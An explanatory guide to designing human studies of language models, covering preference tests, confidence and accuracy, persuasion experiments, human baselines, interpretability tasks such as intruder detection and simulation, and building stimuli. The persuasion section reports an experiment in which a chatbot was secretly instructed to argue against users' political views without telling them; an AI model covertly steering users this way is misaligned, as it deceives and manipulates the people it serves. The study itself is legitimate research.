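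An average preference can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose 70% of patients under 35 prefer model A's letters and 70% of patients over 55 prefer model B's. With equal numbers of each, the overall result is a tie. The hospital might conclude that it doesn't matter which model it uses, even though most patients in its hip replacement clinic would prefer model B. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data, which gives a better national average, but a hospital's patients are usually older than the general population.

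Participants can also compare models only on qualities that their outputs reveal. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Participants had picked their own topics, and most asked for information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking. Few of those conversations would have led a model to produce anything unsafe, so the ties don't show that the models are equally safe. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing such qualities with scenarios written for the purpose.

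The HUMAINE team works for Prolific, a company that supplies study participants and so has a commercial interest in human evaluation, though it has released the HUMAINE data for others to check. Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026) reports a pool of over 200,000 people in 45 countries.

### Fluent, confident and wrong

People sometimes prefer a wrong answer because it reads smoothly and sounds confident. Those qualities are easy to notice, whereas checking a fact takes effort and often requires knowledge that the reader doesn't have. They are fairly useful clues to accuracy when the writer is human, because people tend to write more fluently about things they know, but a language model can write just as fluently when it has the facts wrong.

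In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models are wrong when they use confident wording. They asked three models 7,494 exam-style questions in each of five languages, and had them include a phrase expressing how sure they were. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was wrong about half the time. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably get more of the questions right.

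Rathi and colleagues also showed participants hard geography questions with the beginning of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves. People generally relied less on a model that hedged. But they relied on plain statements, with no expression of confidence, even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely say how sure they are unless someone asks, so their wrong answers are usually plain statements too, which people are most inclined to trust.

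The same problem affects preference scores. Petrova and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), which found that people's feedback under-represents factual errors and that assertive wording biases it. A team can check for this in its own study by including some pairs in which it knows one answer is wrong. If participants often pick the wrong answer when it sounds confident, their preferences aren't a good guide to accuracy, and someone with access to the facts will have to check the answers separately.

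### Counting errors

Participants can also mark each error they find. This makes them read closely and shows the researchers where the errors are. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators checked English-to-Japanese translations. They highlighted each error, labelled it minor or major, and then scored the translation from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, the researchers varied how many translations of the same text appeared on screen together.

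| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two translators' scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

The translators worked 31% faster and agreed more closely when they saw three translations on screen instead of one at a time, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three. The translators were faster partly because they didn't have to reread the original for each translation. However, they also marked fewer errors. Perhaps seeing the alternatives stopped them from flagging acceptable wording, or perhaps they missed real errors. Measuring speed and agreement can't show which explanation is right, but testing translators on passages with known errors could.

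The number of translations shown at a time also affected the ranking. One of the ten translations was by a professional human translator. It ranked fifth by average score when the translators rating the work saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three.

Error counts depend on the annotators. In a smaller trial by the same team, a different group of translators, also seeing one translation at a time, marked 3.5 errors and took 167 seconds per passage. The trial included fewer systems, which accounts for some of the difference, but comparing error counts from studies that used different annotators would clearly be a mistake.

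Marking passages can add little time if people have to read carefully anyway. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared long answers to deliberately difficult queries. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds per pair, and doing this and marking specific passages took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

A total error count can mislead when the errors aren't equally serious. In a hospital letter, five awkward phrases matter less than one wrong dose, so a study needs to distinguish at least between minor and major errors. A letter with no errors could also leave out what the patient wanted to know.

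### Guessing from a clue

None of these tasks shows whether anyone can use the output. The medical-advice trial tested this directly by having people make decisions with a chatbot's help, but it needed 1,298 participants. Researchers can use a game to answer a narrower question for much less money.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) is based on Wavelength, a game in which one player sees a target on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue. Another player sees the scale and the clue and guesses where the target is. For example, on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100) with a target of 70, someone gave the clue "early winter", and the average guess was 76.3. The quality of a clue is measured by how close people's guesses come to the target, so nobody has to rate it.

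The researchers set 100 problems and recruited 708 participants. Participants wrote five clues for each problem, and the researchers added a sixth. Fifteen people guessed from each clue, then 25 more guessed from the best clue for each problem, giving that clue 40 guesses in total. The roughly 11,500 guesses cost around $1,000, or about nine cents each. Writing the clues cost about $120 and testing the models' clues on people cost about $150, for a total of around $1,270.

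In most tests of models' clues, the guesser was also a model, Qwen3 32B. It missed the target by 6.79 points on average with the best set of its own clues, and by 9.85 with human clues. People guessed better with the human clues, missing by 8.98 points compared with 11.61 for the model's clues. The likely reason is that Qwen3 produced its best clues by generating many candidates and favouring those from which a language model would probably guess the target, so the clues suited a model better than they suited people.

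The human clues also had an advantage because each was the best of six, chosen by how well people guessed from it, while nobody tested the model's candidates on people first. The result therefore shows that the model's clues were worse than good human clues, but not necessarily worse than the average person's.

The study was cheap because each guess was quick and had a known right answer. The hospital could do something similar, such as giving patients a letter and asking what date they should stop taking a medicine. But such a simple task leaves out most of what happens in a conversation. In the study, the guesser couldn't ask what the clue meant, and players didn't get to know each other over several rounds as they would in the real game.

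### Two meanings of "persuasive"

To measure how persuasive a model is, researchers usually instruct it to change participants' minds about a political issue, have participants discuss the issue with it, and then measure their opinions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models, and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In the usual design, researchers arrange the persuasive conversation, but in ordinary chatbot use the issue might never come up.

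Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both situations in one experiment. They built a chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For the first group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. It didn't tell the user it was doing this. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

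The researchers measured support for paying everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a finer scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect partly because it seldom raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even though the team had added an economic news story and some suggested topics to create more openings. But the arguments also had little effect on the people who did see them. Velez and colleagues estimate that effect at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In a typical covert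 conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

Timing may also matter, because participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation but weeks after some of the covert arguments. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 after three weeks. If opinions on basic income behave similarly, some of the 21 points would also fade.

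Calling a model "persuasive" can therefore mean that it changes the minds of people who argue with it, or that it changes opinion among everyone who uses it. A developer comparing how well two models argue needs the first measure, while an election regulator worried that a company might secretly instruct its chatbot to sway voters needs the second. The regulator would badly overestimate the danger by taking the 21 points and assuming that every user has such a conversation.

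The field experiment was limited in that it covered one issue, the instruction to the chatbot was deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. It also took much more work than a survey experiment, because the team had to build and run a chatbot for three months and pay people to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks. But the team could measure things that can't be measured in a single sitting. For example, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

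### Giving people and models the same task

When people attempt the model's task themselves, researchers can see how hard the task is and whether people and models make the same mistakes. In the Wug test, a simple example, researchers show children a "wug" and then two of them to find out whether they can apply a grammatical rule to a word they have never heard. Because the word is new, children who say "wugs" can't have memorised the answer.

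*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of forming plurals, with versions in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish that each use 30 invented nouns. The test was given to 160 adults, 40 native speakers per language, and to six models. In one item, a "sottle" appears in the garden, then another, and the participant has to type the word for two of them.

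People's accuracy was 84.8% in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. Four of the models got everything right in Spanish. BERT, a much older model, got almost nothing right in any language. Without BERT, people and models did not differ significantly overall, but the models did significantly better in English.

The English speakers' wrong answers probably don't mean that they are bad at forming plurals. Some made typing mistakes, such as "macumber" for "mucumbers", or turned the made-up word "fomputer" into "computer". Others gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", presumably thinking of words like "cacti", and the scoring counted that as wrong. Researchers should count typing mistakes if they want to compare how often people and models make mistakes in practice, but they need to separate them from grammatical errors if they want to compare knowledge of the rule.

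The team also removed participants who got less than half of the items right. The same rule would remove BERT, so the comparison is fairer without that rule.

A cheaper approach is to reuse people's answers from earlier studies. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 13 psychological tests into text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It compared the results with published human data, mostly records of individual participants, so it didn't have to recruit anyone.

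In one of the tests, the n-back task, letters appear one after another and the participant says whether the current letter matches the one two steps earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at a different distance. Lures fooled both people and models more often than ordinary letters did. But the models also claimed a match on 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people, so the shared difficulty with lures doesn't necessarily mean that they do the task in a similar way. In the Stroop test, participants name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5% for people and from 92.6% to 55.5% for models. Among the nine largest models, the gap with people was much smaller on the Stroop test, but not on the n-back task. Hou and colleagues didn't test any closed models, so the results don't cover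 the strongest ones.

Averages can hide differences like these. A model that gives every sarcastic sentence a 6 has the same average as people who give half of them a 9 and half a 3. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. For each type of sentence, GPT-4's average ratings mostly correlated well with people's. The researchers then looked at which sentences people rated similarly to one another, and whether the models grouped them the same way. On this measure, the models matched people less closely than two groups of students matched each other.

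### Making the comparison fair

Using old records saves money, but it means people and models took different versions of the test. One of CogBattery's tests asks participants to recall a list of 16 words. On the first attempt, the models recalled 13.5 words on average and people 7.2, but the list was still in the models' input when they answered. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure memory. In the n-back task, the models could also see the earlier letters and had no time limit, but they had no practice round. No people have taken the text versions, so we can't tell how much of each gap comes from the change of format. Giving the text versions to a few dozen people would help, though it would bring back some of the cost.

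The labels on answer options can also affect which one a model chooses. Another CogBattery test has participants classify strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on being right. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, which looks like a failure to notice when they are unsure. Hou and colleagues reran the test with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, so much of the apparent caution or recklessness was a preference for a label.

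*On the Same Wavelength?* did more to keep the conditions equal. People and models received very similar written instructions. The researchers asked people to think for at least 20 seconds before writing a clue and 10 seconds before guessing. They tested the models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The conditions under which people do a task can change whether they outscore a model. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 models on questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models beat them. On one benchmark, V\*, the published human score is 98.95%, but the study's participants reached only 60.6% in the best condition. The images contain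 small details, and participants couldn't zoom in.

What counts as equal conditions for people and models depends on the purpose of the study. To find out whether a model handles language as people do, researchers should give both the same material, the same instructions and, as far as possible, the same access to earlier context. To find out whether a model could take over writing a clinician's letters, they should give the clinician the notes, templates and time available at work, and give the model whatever tools the hospital would provide. Taking away the clinician's templates to match a model that has none would make the conditions more equal, but the comparison would be less useful because clinicians have templates at work.

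### Who counts as the human baseline

A human baseline is hard to interpret if readers don't know whose score it is. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they could use. Under the standard, developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's, and those without a human baseline should explain why.

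The human baseline sometimes combines results from many people. *On the Same Wavelength?* measures human accuracy by averaging 40 guesses and scoring the average. If the target is 70 and two people guess 50 and 90, their average is exactly right, although each of them was 20 points off. A model that matches this baseline is therefore doing better than most individual players. CogBattery uses different groups of people for different tests. The word-list scores come from 130 healthy volunteers and the betting scores from 40 people in another study, and no group took all 13 tests.

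The natural baseline for the hospital is the doctors who write the letters now. The hospital should report the spread of the doctors' scores as well as the average, because a model that beats the average doctor may still write worse letters than a third of them.

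## Choosing a task that tests a model's internals

A patient can read a letter and say whether it's clear, but nobody can do that with a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers. To test whether people understand a latent, or an explanation of how a model reached its answer, researchers have to turn it into something people can look at and then ask a question with a right answer. Participants might look for the example that doesn't belong (an intrusion task) or predict what the model will do (a simulation test).

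### The word intrusion task

Intrusion tasks come from research on topic models, an older kind of program that finds themes in large collections of documents. A topic model learns a set of "topics", each of which assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A topic that gives high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director" seems to be about entertainment. Researchers often printed a few topics like this in their papers and assumed that topics in general made sense.

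Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption as follows.

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, which is a word with a low probability in this topic and a high probability in another. The high probability elsewhere stops people from spotting the intruder just because it's a rare word.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask which one doesn't belong.

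Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". Given "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and one guess in six will be right. A topic's score is the share of participants who pick the intruder:

score = (participants who chose the intruder) / (all participants)

Eight people did each set. They were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and earned between 7 and 15 cents for ten sets.

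A low score doesn't always mean that people saw no pattern. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder. Guesses would have been scattered, but these participants agreed that "taxis" didn't belong with the other four words. It's therefore worth recording which option people choose as well as whether they are right.

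At the time, researchers usually evaluated topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents they hadn't seen. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model generally made the best predictions, but people found its topics the least coherent. The test may partly explain this result, because this model's topics are often related, so an intruder from a neighbouring topic might fit in quite well.

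### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to the latents of sparse autoencoders. They used short passages instead of single words, because many latents are active on several words in a row. The model was SmolLM2, which has 135 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Each trial works like this:

1. Choose a latent. Sort the texts that activate it into ten groups by how strongly they do so, and pick one group at random.
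2. Take four texts from that group, each 32 tokens long.
3. Add an intruder of the same length, which activates other latents but not this one.
4. In the four texts, highlight the tokens on which the latent is active. In the intruder, highlight a similar number of tokens at random, so that the highlighting alone doesn't give the answer away.
5. Ask which of the five texts is the intruder. Someone who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

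For a latent that is active on words for relatives, four of the texts might have "aunt", "grandfather", "cousins" and "sister" highlighted, while the fifth has "because". The task needs no label, so a latent can score well even if its meaning is hard to describe.

Paulo and Belrose served as their own participants and averaged 65% accuracy across 56 latents. They scored above 80% on a third of them and below 30% on one in seven. They might have remembered a latent from an earlier trial, so they mixed the order of the trials to avoid long runs of the same one.

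The score depends on the group randomly chosen in the first step. Accuracy averaged 78% on the texts that activated a latent most strongly, so a study that showed only those texts would make the latents look clearer than they are. In a variation for model judges, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when it came from the weakest group and the other four came from the strongest. So at least some latents respond weakly to one kind of text and strongly to another.

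Paulo and Belrose also gave the original task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although they mostly scored higher than it did. The judge could therefore be used to rank latents, but it would underestimate how many of them people can understand. (With two annotators, the study was one short of the minimum for the alternative annotator test.)

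Two other automated scores matched people less closely. In "fuzzing", a model reads a written description of a latent and judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text fit it. In "detection", the model judges whether a text contains anything that fits the description, with no tokens highlighted. The correlation with people's accuracy was 0.84 for Claude on the intruder task, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Fuzzing and detection both rely on a written description, so a clear latent with a bad description would get a low score.

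### How many trials a latent needs

Paulo and Belrose did about 10 to 20 trials per latent, and only eight for some. They then sorted the latents into bands 20 percentage points wide, from "not interpretable" (below 20%) up to a very high degree of interpretability (80% to 100%). The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, shows how much confidence these bands deserve:

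(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

If a participant gets 13 of 20 trials right, or 65%, the interval runs from about 43% to 82% and covers parts of three bands. With 5 of 8 right, it runs from about 31% to 86% and covers parts of four. Researchers can therefore seldom tell which band a latent belongs in. Narrowing the interval around 65% to a width of 20 percentage points takes about 85 trials per latent, or nearly 4,800 for all 56.

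The average over all the latents is much more reliable. At 15 trials each, it would be based on 840 answers, and the errors for individual latents would largely cancel out. A team comparing two autoencoders should therefore test many latents a few times each, but to make a claim about one particular latent, it needs to test that latent many times.

Showing that people do better than chance takes fewer trials than placing a latent in a band. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to a model that predicts protein structures, with between 24 and 54 trials per latent. It counts a latent as interpretable if at least half the answers are right. Guessing would produce 12 right out of 24 less than once in a thousand tries. But the Wilson interval for 12 out of 24 runs from 31% to 69%, so accuracy on that latent is clearly above chance,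 but the interval is too wide to place it in a band.

The paper also reports a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly better than guessing at the 0.05 level, which 61 of the 141 latents met. Even if none of the latents had a pattern, up to about seven would be expected to pass by luck. The criterion also gets easier to meet as the number of trials grows, because with enough trials a latent that people recognise 25% of the time will pass. A fixed cut-off such as 50% doesn't have this problem.

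### Forward simulation

Recognising a pattern is a fairly weak test of understanding, because someone who understands a model should also be able to predict what it will do. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, usually with an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input.

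In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test whether people understand a model better when its explanations have higher correctness scores. A correctness score estimates how closely an explanation matches what the model used. Researchers who develop explanation methods often compute these scores and tend to assume that a higher score means better understanding.

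The team recruited 200 people, showed each of them a series of wiggly lines, and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each line A or B. Lines with an added peak belonged to class A and lines with an added valley to class B. The peak or valley took up 15% of the line and could be anywhere. It was hard to spot because the rest of the line wandered at random, with ups and downs of about the same size. A coloured heatmap marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used, but participants had to work out for themselves what to look for there.

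The researchers simulated the AI with a rule they had written, so they knew exactly where a correct heatmap should be and could shift it by a chosen amount. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone did 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

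| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did clearly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a fully correct heatmap. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Performance hardly differed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. A developer who raised an explanation method's correctness from 55% to 70% would therefore report real progress, even though the change would not have noticeably helped the people in this experiment.

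Participants were split, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others stayed close to 50%. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. But only 12 of them described the right pattern, while nine described a different one and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have known what to look for but been unable to explain it, since abstract shapes are hard to put into words. Others may have had a wrong idea that happened to give the right predictions.

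Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed, although that group's accuracy was barely above chance.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none. The rule was also far simpler than what a language model does. Explaining a real model is probably harder, and nobody would know exactly how correct the explanation was.

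### Counterfactual simulation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a simulation test in which the explanations were GPT-4's own written reasons for its answers. These reasons are part of the model's output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer, but a simulation test can still show whether they help people predict the model's answers.

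In one item, GPT-4 is asked whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and it answers no. The follow-up question is whether you could do it if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. Participants have to predict GPT-4's answer, whatever they think the right answer is. The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. The 28 participants, all university student volunteers, made predictions first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them.

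With the explanations, participants' accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence in their predictions rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, or it could come from having a second look at the questions, because everyone saw the explanations in the second phase. A control group that answered twice without explanations would have helped separate the effect of the explanations from that of the second look.

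Participants also wrote down their reasoning, which shows how an explanation can mislead. One of GPT-4's explanations compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but lacks the information needed to predict the next answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, such as whether there is a free lunch programme in a question about school meals.

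Accuracy depended heavily on the type of follow-up. When the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time before they saw any explanation, so there was little room for improvement. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, so they must have consistently expected the wrong reaction from GPT-4. A study with more follow-ups of either type would have reported a very different overall accuracy for the same model and participants.

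### Models as simulators

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two model judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These gains are much larger than people's, but the scores aren't comparable because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no.

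The weaker judge's results on one set of follow-ups show how much this matters.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answered | 44.2% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 35.8% | 65.9% |

Most of the 30-point gain comes from the judge answering more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have gone from about 64% to 77%, a gain of about 14 points. This is still more than people gained, but less than half of the reported 30 points.

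The judges' individual predictions didn't match people's very well either. They agreed about 60% of the time overall, not much better than chance. A model judge may be useful for trying out follow-up questions, but these results don't support using one to estimate how much an explanation would help a person.

Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation reveals something about the particular model, because the explanation might just help the predictor answer the question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. When GPT-5-mini was given the step-by-step reasoning of the model it was predicting, its exact-match rate rose by 18.4 points for Mistral and 22.3 for Qwen, an average of 20.3. When it was given Llama 3's reasoning instead, its rate for those two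 models still rose by an average of 18.2 points.

Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which any of the models could have supplied. A human study can include the same control by giving some participants an explanation from a different model. If they predict just as well as the other participants, the explanations contain little information about the model being studied.

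### What a latent does to the output

Intruder detection shows whether people can recognise when a latent is active, but not how the latent affects the model's output. Suppose the hospital's letter-writing model has a latent that is active on doses of medicine, and an engineer suggests strengthening it so that the model copies doses more reliably. Even if participants got every intruder trial right, the hospital wouldn't know whether the change would work, because the latent might have little influence on what the model writes, and another part of the model might do the copying.

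Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that scoring a latent by predicting when it is active is correlational and may miss the latent's effect on the output. The alternative is to intervene by changing the latent's value while the model is running, then check whether the latent's description predicts what happens. A human version could show participants the description and two letters, and ask which letter the model wrote with the latent turned up. Guessing would give 50%, and a high score would mean that people know something about what the latent does.

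A stricter test is to replace the latents' real values with values predicted from their descriptions. If the descriptions capture everything important, the model's performance should hardly change. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, using a language model to predict the values, and reported mostly negative results. A description can be good enough to pick out an intruder but still omit much of what the rest of the model depends on.

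Participants can also succeed by using a pattern that the model doesn't. If a latent is active on numbers and the four texts in a trial all happen to be recipes, someone who thinks the latent is about cooking will still find the intruder. A recipe without numbers would be a better intruder because it would reveal this mistake. Researchers can also ask participants to describe the pattern, as Baer and colleagues did.

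*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people), its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model computed) and its utility (whether it helps people achieve something). GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence by more than a point on a five-point scale, so they were evidently plausible. They had little utility for predicting the model's answers, and the experiment didn't test their faithfulness.

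### Trained and random networks

A score meant to measure what a model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on all of them. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

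The trained and random networks got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models. The team also tested a control that represented a word with different random numbers every time it appeared. The control's scores were close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores.

A random network can score well because each word enters it as the same list of numbers every time. The random weights scramble that list in much the same way whenever the word appears, so the autoencoder can still learn a latent for the word. In one untrained network, a latent was active on "papers" whether the text was about abrasive papers or a driver's documents. The latent's description accurately mentioned the word "papers", even though the network hadn't learned anything about papers.

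Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how a latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token i. The entropy H is 0 if all the activity is on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, as you'd expect if latents there respond to ideas that different words can express. It generally stayed lower in the random networks. Only the trained networks had high-entropy latents that also scored well.

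Heap and colleagues note that the result doesn't mean sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had found that automated scores did separate a trained network from a random one. That study used a network with only one layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models.

Heap and colleagues used a model judge, and people's accuracy is only moderately correlated with fuzzing scores, so their result doesn't show whether human participants would separate the networks any better. Bricken and colleagues had a person score latents without knowing where they came from, but they compared the latents with individual neurons, which scored much lower.

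Standard intruder detection probably wouldn't distinguish a trained network from a random one. If four texts have "papers" highlighted and the fifth has "yesterday", anyone can find the intruder. The random network's single-word latents might even score higher than a trained network's more abstract ones. Participants would be correctly identifying when a latent is active, but their accuracy wouldn't measure what the network has learned.

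A human test of this could be quite small. Mixing 50 latents from a trained network with 50 from a random one, and running 20 trials on each, would take 2,000 trials. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for latents that respond to one word and those that respond to many. If people's results follow the pattern in the automated scores, accuracy will be similar for the two networks on the single-word latents and higher for the trained network on the rest.

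## Building the stimuli

Badly built items can spoil a study before any participant responds to them. The hospital comparing two models' rewrites of its clinic letters builds its items in the following steps.

1. Define the population. Decide which letters the conclusion should cover, such as every outpatient letter sent last year.
2. Sample or write the items. Draw letters at random from that population, or write new ones if privacy rules out real letters. The number of letters limits how precise the result can be.
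3. Match the versions, so that they differ only in the property being tested.
4. Randomise the order in which each participant sees the items, and the side of the screen if two appear together.
5. Pilot the items on a few people who won't take part in the main study, and repair or drop any that they misread.
6. Freeze the items, the questions and the answer key before collecting the main data, and keep a dated copy.

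### From 97,707 pages to 222 puzzles

Sampling stimuli often means discarding many candidates, and every rule for discarding them changes the population being sampled. The Dutch word puzzles that van Noord and Voors (2026) built to test language models in *The Shared Word* illustrate this. Each puzzle has three clues that point to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to "advocaat".

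The pair started with 97,707 Dutch Wikipedia pages that list the different meanings of a title. About half had too few links to supply three clues. Keeping only titles found in a database of Dutch words left 5,723. Further filters cut these to 2,087 by removing descriptions that contained the answer and subjects that few people look up. The curators then rejected 1,519 by hand, mostly because a clue was obscure or two clues had the same meaning. A last check for puzzles with several answers or unnecessary clues left 222.

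The results therefore apply to puzzles that two people considered fair, not to ambiguous Dutch words in general. This choice is reasonable, and readers can judge it because the paper gives the count at every stage. *On the Same Wavelength?* similarly used 50 of the game's more than 200 pairs of opposites, favouring the less subjective ones. People probably agree more on these than they would in an ordinary game.

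Even after these checks, seven puzzles had another valid answer, which van Noord and Voors noticed only when they analysed wrong answers. They added the alternatives to the key. If a key changes after data collection, the team should rescore all human and model answers and report the change.

A pilot can catch some of these problems earlier. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a study with 49 participants in which any question someone got wrong appeared again later, and they then had to justify their answer in writing. Someone who simply slipped will often get it right the second time, but a participant who repeats the wrong answer and gives a sensible reason may have found a fault in the question.

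Pilot responses should not be included in the main results. The Wavelength study's final results include the guesses used to select each clue. Some clues must have been selected partly because those guesses happened to be accurate, so new guesses alone would probably have been slightly less accurate.

Language models can do some of the early screening of stimuli. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) compared models' plausibility judgements with people's on four sets of sentences and found that models did well when the aim was just to remove implausible ones. Matching two sets closely on plausibility takes finer judgement, so it's safer to leave that to people.

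### Matching on a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the property being tested:

- The key to the cabinets is on the table.
- The key to the cabinets are on the table.

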